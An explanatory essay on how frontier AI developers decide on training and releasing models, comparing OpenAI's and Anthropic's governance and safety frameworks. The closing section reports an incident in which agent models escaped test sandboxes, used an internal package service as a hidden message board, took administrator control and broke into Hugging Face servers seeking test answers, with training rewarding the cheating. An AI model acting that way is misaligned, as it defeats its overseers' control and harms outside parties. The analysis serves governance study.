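# How frontier AI companies make internal decisions, and what policymakers misunderstand about them

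## What a frontier AI company has to decide

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. This takes so much computing power that only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can pay for it. Their staff decide which models to train, how to judge the dangers of each one, which colleagues may use it early, and whether to sell it. They make most of these decisions in private, and outsiders usually see only a product announcement, a price and perhaps a technical report. Legislators and regulators who want to write rules for these decisions have to reconstruct how they are made from scattered evidence.

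### The companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. The Foundation started with 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%; staff and other investors held the rest. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions and, increasingly, from businesses, which now bring in most of its revenue, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $10 billion but made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As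 Losses Mount* (2026), so it still depends on investors.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Buyers of those shares got little say, because one share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models process. Five customers account for about a quarter of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Amazon and Google are large shareholders that also supply Anthropic's computing power, resell Claude and build competing models. In 2025, 47%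 of Anthropic's sales went through the two companies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is also listed and earns most of its money the same way. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of shareholder votes. Neither company has to sell access to AI models to pay its staff.

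Microsoft, another listed company, earns most of its money from cloud computing and business software. It trains its own models, but its finances also depend on OpenAI. Its stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue that quarter. Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox. It was also about as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter.

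xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, merged into his rocket and satellite company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Most of that came from renting out computing capacity, with Anthropic and Google among the tenants, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

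The leading Chinese developers differ in ownership and funding. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is a listed e-commerce and cloud company. Moonshot AI is a start-up that relies on investors. These companies often publish their models for anyone to download, which makes a release much harder to take back.

### From research idea to retirement

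This example follows Heron, an invented model at an invented company. Most frontier models go through roughly the same steps, though job titles vary between real companies and the steps often overlap.

Heron starts when a researcher finds, in small experiments, that a change in the training method gives better results for the same computing power. Research managers decide whether to build the change into the next large model, and they can easily drop it later. Executives then have to find the *compute*, meaning the chips and the electricity to run them. They divide what the company has between training, smaller experiments and paying customers, and every team wants more. They can move chips between teams within days, but the contracts for those chips are harder to change. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, at about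 $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Many of its agreements allow no cancellation or require payment regardless of use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Executives under contracts like these would still have to pay for the chips if they postponed Heron.

The next stage is pre-training, in which Heron learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and computer code. This happens in a *training run*, one continuous computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The head of research proposes the size of the model and the mix of data. Senior executives approve the start because the run will occupy a large share of the company's chips for weeks or months. Engineers regularly save a copy of the parameters, called a *checkpoint*. If the run goes wrong, they return to the last good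 checkpoint and try again. Stopping is therefore technically easy, though the company does not get back the time or money it has spent.

In *reinforcement learning*, Heron attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. Team leaders choose the tasks and scoring rules, making a great many decisions, few of which reach an executive. Several teams may start separate runs from the same checkpoint and later combine or discard the results, so for a while "Heron" is a family of related models. Engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint if they find a problem, but a careless scoring rule can train a bad habit into the model that nobody notices for months, and by then other work may depend on the flawed version.

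Meanwhile the company tests Heron. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure usefulness and others measure danger, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safety staff run the dangerous-capability tests, sometimes with outside experts, and compare the results with the company's *safety framework*, its published rules for judging severe risks and choosing safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users or protecting it from theft. Many frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires safeguards against that danger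 before release, and for a more extreme level of ability it requires them while the model is still in development.

Twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, had proposed the idea in 2023. It found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework had thresholds but no such conditions.

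A senior manager or a committee turns Heron's results into a judgement about risk. Staff can easily repeat a test, but the judgement goes out of date if training continues after the tests. The judgement also depends on somebody having thought of the right dangers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

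Heron may already be in use inside the company. *Internal deployment* means the developer's own staff and systems use a model for real tasks, before or without a public release. The heads of research and engineering usually decide this, often giving access to one team at a time. They can withdraw access in minutes, but it is harder to remove the code Heron has already written for the company's systems or the training data it has produced for its successor.

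A *release* makes the model available to people outside the company. The company first releases Heron to a few customers. Product, sales and safety staff draw up the list, and a senior executive approves it. The company can cut these customers off later, though that would do some damage to its contracts and reputation.

The chief executive or a small leadership group normally decides on general release, with advice from the safety and product teams. The company may publish a *system card*, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, although Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of such documents as uneven. Staff can restrict Heron or switch it off after release if it runs only on servers that the company controls, but if the company publishes the parameters as a file, nobody can recall the copies.

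Financial pressure is strongest at this point, because an executive who delays a good model also delays revenue that the finance department has already counted on. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled after the weak debut of GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times.

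After the launch, product teams keep changing Heron. They swap in newer checkpoints, loosen or tighten filters, connect new tools and offer cheaper versions. Most of these changes are easy to reverse, and relatively junior people make many of them. Larger updates get a new version number and can follow quickly. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

Eventually a successor does the same work better or more cheaply, and product managers set a date for Heron's retirement. The company can bring the model back as long as it keeps the parameters, but customers who built products on Heron still have to move to another model.

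### The simple picture from outside

People who see only the launch can easily oversimplify the process, imagining that a unified company finishes a single model, tests it once, and then decides on a single day whether to release it.

This picture combines several assumptions, and perhaps no official holds all of them. It is convenient for drafting laws, because a legal duty needs someone to bear it, something it applies to and usually a date. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires "a large frontier developer" to describe how it assesses whether "a frontier model" has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This wording does not show that the drafters believed the simple picture, because a statute has to name a responsible party, and the same passage allows for several tiers of threshold.

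No part of this picture fits Heron's history well. The people who choose scoring rules, run safety tests and forecast sales want different things from the model. There are many checkpoints, and the version that staff tested may differ from the version that customers get. METR found that companies' own frameworks typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. Access widens in steps, starting inside the company. The idea of a single decision day is most accurate for a model whose parameters the company publishes, because publication can't be undone.

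### Where the evidence comes from

Almost everything that outsiders know about these decisions comes from seven kinds of source, and each has a bias.

- *Company documents*, such as safety frameworks and system cards, record what a company promised or chose to disclose, and their writers know that customers and regulators will read them.
- *Incident reports* cover only the failures that somebody noticed, and the company involved usually writes the account.
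- *Court records* contain sworn testimony and internal messages, but each side selects them to win a case, and they are often years old.
- *Securities filings* carry legal penalties for misleading investors, so lawyers list every risk they can think of while executives try to sell the shares.
- *Leaks* reveal what a company wanted to keep private, but the leaker decides which parts come out.
- *Former staff* know how decisions went in their own corner of the company; some left angry, and some still own shares.
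- *Outside assessors* form their own judgement, but only about what the company lets them see, and they may need its goodwill to return.

Press reports based on confidential information can sometimes be checked against public sources. In September 2026 Reuters saw a copy of Anthropic's confidential filing for its share sale and reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Anthropic published the filing in October, and the figures were $4.59 billion and $8.06 billion. The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's sales can only partly be checked this way. Unnamed people told the newspaper that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had publicly given a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September, which matches what they said about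 that month. The claim that the November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook comes from one of those unnamed people.

Even when a filing's figures are accurate, readers can disagree about how to interpret the rest. Anthropic's filing has about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that the company could not insure itself against the damages from a catastrophic AI incident, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The length of the risk section does not answer that complaint, because lawyers would want those pages in the filing however much weight executives give to safety when a launch is due.

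## Who can approve or stop a model

When safety staff and sales staff disagree about a launch at OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive has picked makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other executive decide together. Both companies also have specialists who give advice and boards that can intervene. An outsider who hears of a "safety committee" could easily assume that no model is released without its consent.

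### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the rules for the company's most capable models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this version, dated April 2025, remained the foundation for handling the most serious risks. Staff first run automated tests on each model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A model that reaches a capability threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

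Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can find that a model has crossed a threshold, ask for deeper testing, and recommend a release or conditions for one. It makes the final decision on whether the framework applies to a borderline model, but not on whether to release a model.

That recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". This one person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. The same person appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, so that SAG cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice.

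A SAG member who wants to hold back a model must therefore argue with the person who decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI says it uses annual terms to bring in fresh perspectives, and they probably do, but they also make it easy to drop a member who objects too often. This is a weakness in the design, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has exploited it.

The board sits above the chief executive and has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of its team on controlling superhuman AI quit, as Holmes reported for The Information. Under the framework, the SSC can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced in October 2025 that the SSC could also order stronger safeguards or even halt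 a release.

These are considerable powers, but the directors have to choose to use them, since the framework does not require their approval for a launch. The directors also depend heavily on executives for information, so they may hear about a dispute only after the chief executive has settled it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026. The central document in the process is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all of the company's publicly available models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Staff specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the policy.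 These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and settle any development or release plans that depend on it.

The RSO approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, ensures that safety work has enough resources, receives complaints about breaches and interprets the policy where it is unclear. On a natural reading, a model can go ahead only if the RSO and the chief executive agree. That would make the RSO the closest either company has to a safety official with a veto. However, the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two, and a chief executive can usually replace an executive who works for them. The RSO also helps to make the decisions that the policy is supposed to constrain. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by requiring that any employee report about the RSO's own conduct go to at least one board member.

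Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They were to elect one of five directors at first, rising in stages to three, a majority. Anthropic says the shares also let the trustees remove the directors they elect. It announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined.

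According to Anthropic's 2026 securities filing, the trust now elects four of the seven directors. It can therefore choose most of the board even though the founders can outvote all the other ordinary shareholders.

Choosing directors gives the trustees only an indirect way to stop a model. Normally the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report first and share it with the board and the LTBT afterwards. Trustees who disagreed would have to persuade the directors to instruct or replace the chief executive, and the model could launch before they finished.

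Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect in April 2026, gave the trust more powers. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report. The company must get the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses and brief the trust regularly. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot block anything, though their criticism could embarrass the company.

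Anthropic's executives need permission in one case. They may argue that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If this argument from *marginal risk* plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This check is limited. The RSO interprets the policy, so would probably judge whether the argument had played a "major role". The board and the trust would also be approving a report that covers several models. Between reports, Anthropic can launch a much stronger model if it publishes an analysis of that model's risks, and the policy does not require the board or the trust to approve that analysis.

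| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence | Staff who test models and safeguards | Staff specialists, who draft the Risk Report |
| Advises | SAG | Colleagues and, usually, outside experts who comment on the report |
| Decides | Chief executive or a person they designate | Chief executive and RSO |
| Must also approve | Nobody | Board and LTBT, if marginal risk plays a major role |
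| Can overrule | Board; SSC can halt a release | Board, through its authority over the executives |
| Receives information | SSC; employees can request a summary | Board and LTBT, after the decision; at least 200 employees see the full report |

### The other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published less about who decides. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind named councils that review its response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Outsiders can't tell from the councils' names who makes the final decision if members disagree with the head of the company.

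*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, gave each framework a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they based on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%.

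| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee | Go/no-go rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 50% or more |

Most of these companies have a written procedure for deciding whether a model may go ahead, but far fewer describe an executive or committee whose main job is to manage risk. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for its risk committee after listing the four officers who sit on it.

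Microsoft did best of the twelve companies on naming who owns a risk, because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define the job. Meta refers to a leadership team that makes the decisions. It commits to stopping development if safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who overruled him could lose their seats. xAI kept the most discretion, because under its framework it only "may" shut down a system temporarily if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

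These scores measure documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a company's practice may be better or worse than its paperwork. A company can also score well for a body with no binding power. OpenAI got 90% for having an advisory committee because its framework describes SAG's duties in detail, even though the leadership can ignore SAG. The study also predates Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026. They could not tell from the earlier policy whether the RSO was meant to make decisions or to challenge them, but under the 2026 text the RSO clearly makes them.

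### What happened when a board used its power

The strongest test of formal authority at a frontier developer came on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full legal power over the company, including the power to dismiss him. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned as chief executive within five days.

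Three of the directors who had voted against Altman left the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the three had been focused on the safety of very advanced AI and that their removal "sealed the deal". He thought Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" since then, but said he had not seen what went on behind the scenes.

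The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the company could fall apart if staff and investors didn't accept the decision. Employees could leave for Microsoft, which was ready to hire them, and many held shares that would lose value if the company collapsed.

The dispute was about Altman's candour and leadership, so it does not show what would happen if a board tried to delay one model. A delay would threaten far fewer people's jobs and savings than dismissing a popular chief executive, so directors might find it easier to carry out. But if the chief executive refused to comply, the board would again have to decide whether to fire him. The same is true today of the OpenAI Foundation, which can replace the company's directors at any time, and of Anthropic's trust. Using their largest powers would be so disruptive that an executive can reasonably expect never to face them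 over a single launch.

### Where the safety staff sit

A chief executive can change what the safety staff recommend without ever overruling them, by changing whom they work for. OpenAI has done this repeatedly. In May 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and moved the researchers into its general research division. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

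In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which relayed a Wired report. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

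Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different stages of building and releasing a model. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can object to a careless scoring rule on the day they write it. An inspector who first sees the model shortly before launch may find the resulting bad behavior too late to remove it easily. But a safety researcher whose manager is also responsible for making models more capable may find it harder to argue that a finished model should wait. Glaese now has to weigh both safety and capability, and she may settle some disagreements before SAG or the chief executive hears of them.

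It is less clear whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had done so at the end of July, but OpenAI denied it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts. TNW updated the article after the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

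The two sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks within existing teams. OpenAI added that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a team still exists once its work has been divided this way.

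TNW objected that no single team now had the whole picture. That may be true of teams, but according to OpenAI, Jain oversees all three areas, and SAG still receives reports on each. The article also made a fair case for the change, arguing that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team and that specialists who sit with the engineers may find it easier to get something fixed.

The reorganisation looked worse because of its timing. It came amid a run of departures, and weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke among the departures, along with Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing and described the changes as streamlining. None of this shows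 that it moved the safety staff to weaken them. In August, after both changes, it slowed work on its next model because of the danger the model posed.

The reorganisations changed who prepares the evidence that SAG reads and who can pressure those people before they submit it. They did not change the formal chain of authority, in which SAG advises and the chief executive decides. An outsider who studied only the framework would not have noticed the difference.

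### Does anyone have to clear a model?

Jennings's announcement about OpenAI described a power to halt releases. It did not claim that the SSC approves every model, but with so many groups involved, readers could assume that a safety team or board committee must clear each release. If a committee must approve a launch, its silence or a missed meeting delays the model. If it may only intervene, the launch goes ahead unless the committee acts.

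The assumption that a separate safety department must approve a model is wrong at OpenAI and partly right at Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release, the leadership can decide without it, and the Safety and Security Committee does not have to vote. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer normally has to approve, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But the Responsible Scaling Officer is a senior executive, so that approval does not come from a separate safety department either.

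California's Senate Bill 53 does not depend on the assumption. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive released a model against SAG's advice. The framework expressly allows that, so the override by itself would not be a violation. State lawyers would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, and the framework leaves that judgement to the chief executive as well. The law can therefore do little about decisions that a company's own rules leave to one person.

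### The case for letting executives decide

There are good reasons to give a chief executive the last word. SAG's members assess a few kinds of severe harm, but a release also affects security, contracts, customers and the company's ability to pay for its next model. Few people in the company see all of this. A safety specialist may know better than anyone how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, but not know how much a three-month delay would cost the company.

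Delay can also carry risks. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Executives are better placed than a testing team to judge whether this is true at a given time, because it depends on how far along competitors are and how they would react. The argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep going, which is perhaps why Anthropic asks for approval from the board and the trust when it relies on a similar one.

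A person with a veto may use it too often, because they would take the blame for a harmful launch but get little credit for a useful one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar problem with judging people by results, because a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. The paper calls for reviews to consider whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

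The last argument is that committee members can blame one another when something they approved goes wrong. A chief executive who has accepted the remaining risk cannot shift the blame this way, and investors, courts and legislators know whom to question.

These arguments support giving the final decision to an executive, but not every power that OpenAI's chief executive has. An executive could decide every case and still have to wait for SAG's advice, and someone else could choose SAG's members. OpenAI records SAG's reasoning and publishes its own reasons for major releases, but the framework does not require those published reasons to mention that SAG advised against the launch. Outsiders can hardly hold the chief executive to account for overruling SAG if they never learn that it happened.

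That person is also under strong pressure. OpenAI is losing money and has been preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive in that position can sincerely believe that a risk is acceptable partly because avoiding it would be so expensive. A safety adviser who owns shares in the company can be influenced in the same way, but does not usually have to explain a missed sales target to investors.

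### A test of real authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether a company's claims about control mean anything. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system while stopping still helps, with consequences for those who fail to act when they should. When a company explains who can say no, its answer must contain four things:

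- *A named owner*: a person with defined authority, rather than a committee or a job title.
- *A date*: when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- *A number*: something outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- *A stop*: one that someone has used, or tested under independent observation. A company that has done neither should admit it.

Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about who decides. Anthropic's policy assigns the decision to two officeholders whom anyone can identify. OpenAI's policy assigns it to the chief executive or an unnamed designee, so outsiders cannot be sure who made a particular decision. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards for a model at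 that level even during development. The announcement attributed the conclusion to "us". Ten days later, TNW noted that OpenAI had still not said who decided to slow the model.

Both companies publish dates in their policies and announcements, but neither policy commits the company to publishing the numbers that Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted. Anthropic promises to share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and OpenAI promises to document SAG's reasoning, but outsiders cannot learn from either promise how often anyone objected or whether an objection changed the outcome. A company with no recorded stops might have excellent early discussions or a staff too timid to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore cared more about how many decisions changed after a challenge than about how many launches someone stopped.

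Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack and the early evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards more urgent. The pause shows that OpenAI can interrupt valuable work when its leaders want to, but it isn't evidence that SAG or the SSC could have forced a pause on an unwilling chief executive, which is the harder case and matters most to outsiders.

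The attack also shows that the authority to stop something is useless to people who do not know they need to use it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Until then, even a safety officer with an absolute veto would have had no reason to use it.

OpenAI's response came closer to passing the test than anything in its framework. Its new monitoring tools should alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune reported that those staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outsiders could check whether the time limit was met, and the rule requires people well below the chief executive to stop work. It applies to training and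 testing, but OpenAI has no equivalent rule for a finished model that the chief executive wants to release.

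## Deciding to start, continue or pause a training run

### Dividing the chips

Executives who approve a training run are mostly allocating computing power that the company agreed to pay for long before. They divide it among four uses. Serving customers requires chips for *inference*, which means running a model to produce output. Training runs need large blocks of chips for weeks at a time. Researchers need smaller numbers for experiments, and safety staff need chips to test and monitor models. These uses overlap. For example, a reinforcement learning (RL) run includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before anyone can score the attempt.

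Suppose the company that makes Heron, the invented model, rents 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each. It uses 40,000 to serve customers, 35,000 to train Heron, 20,000 for experiments and 5,000 for safety work. If it pauses the training for two weeks, it still owes about $35 million for those chips. It can lend some of them to researchers, or use them to serve more customers if there is demand. But if the finance department expects Heron to bring in $500 million a month, launching two weeks late postpones more than $230 million in sales, and the executives will worry about that far more than the rent.

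Real contracts are much larger and run for years. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, mainly for computing, or about $2.7 billion every two weeks. The Information estimated that Anthropic entered computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues noted.

A company signs such contracts on the assumption that future models will earn enough to pay for them, so a late model leaves it with less money to cover the bill. The contracts determine what the company pays, but its executives still choose what to run, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that investors' capital will prevent the companies from slowing down.

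### The warnings about testing

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time, according to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

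The report did not name the executives who answered the emails. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. That does not show that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety and took reports and concerns seriously. He pointed to its internal channels for raising safety issues and said it had slowed some development. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

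The newspaper saw the emails, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from unnamed workers. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's own documents support the employees' main complaint, that some tests ran without monitoring, though the documents differ about how much research was monitored. OpenAI's most useful monitoring tool reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. In August OpenAI said it had concentrated this monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced RL runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. Eight days later, in its technical report on the attack, OpenAI said the focus had been on staff's use of coding models "rather than research workloads".

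### From the first sighting to the attack

The models involved were working as *agents*, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI trains and tests agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computers meant to limit what the agents can reach. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could fetch software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI ran internally.

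On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others added their own notes, and agents began using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access at about that time. The activity nevertheless continued for weeks.

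Stopping then would have caused fairly little disruption. In May and June, OpenAI was starting RL runs for several research models that it did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A pause would have delayed researchers' work but would not have postponed a launch.

Continuing had a downside that nobody had noticed yet. One of these research models later drove the attack. When staff reviewed the records of a run that contributed to that model, they found that agents had probed their surroundings and sent each other unauthorised messages more often as training went on. Some agents earned rewards after cheating in this way, so training was strengthening the habit. The evidence was in the company's logs while the run was under way, but nobody was looking for it.

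On 27 June a security tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In this case the people who had the information also made the decision, and they judged wrongly. Stopping would have meant losing one evaluation run, which they could have repeated.

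The agents' activity took Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day staff opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

OpenAI said the leaders responsible for handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. A team had seen the messages in May, and the on-call responders had described the board eight days before, but neither finding had reached the leaders. The leaders dealt with the break-in they knew about, and testing resumed after a delay of about two days.

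Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another security alert, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

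The company took more than a week to stop everything. Staff began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the day of the alert, and blocked the test entirely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July the company ended all training of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

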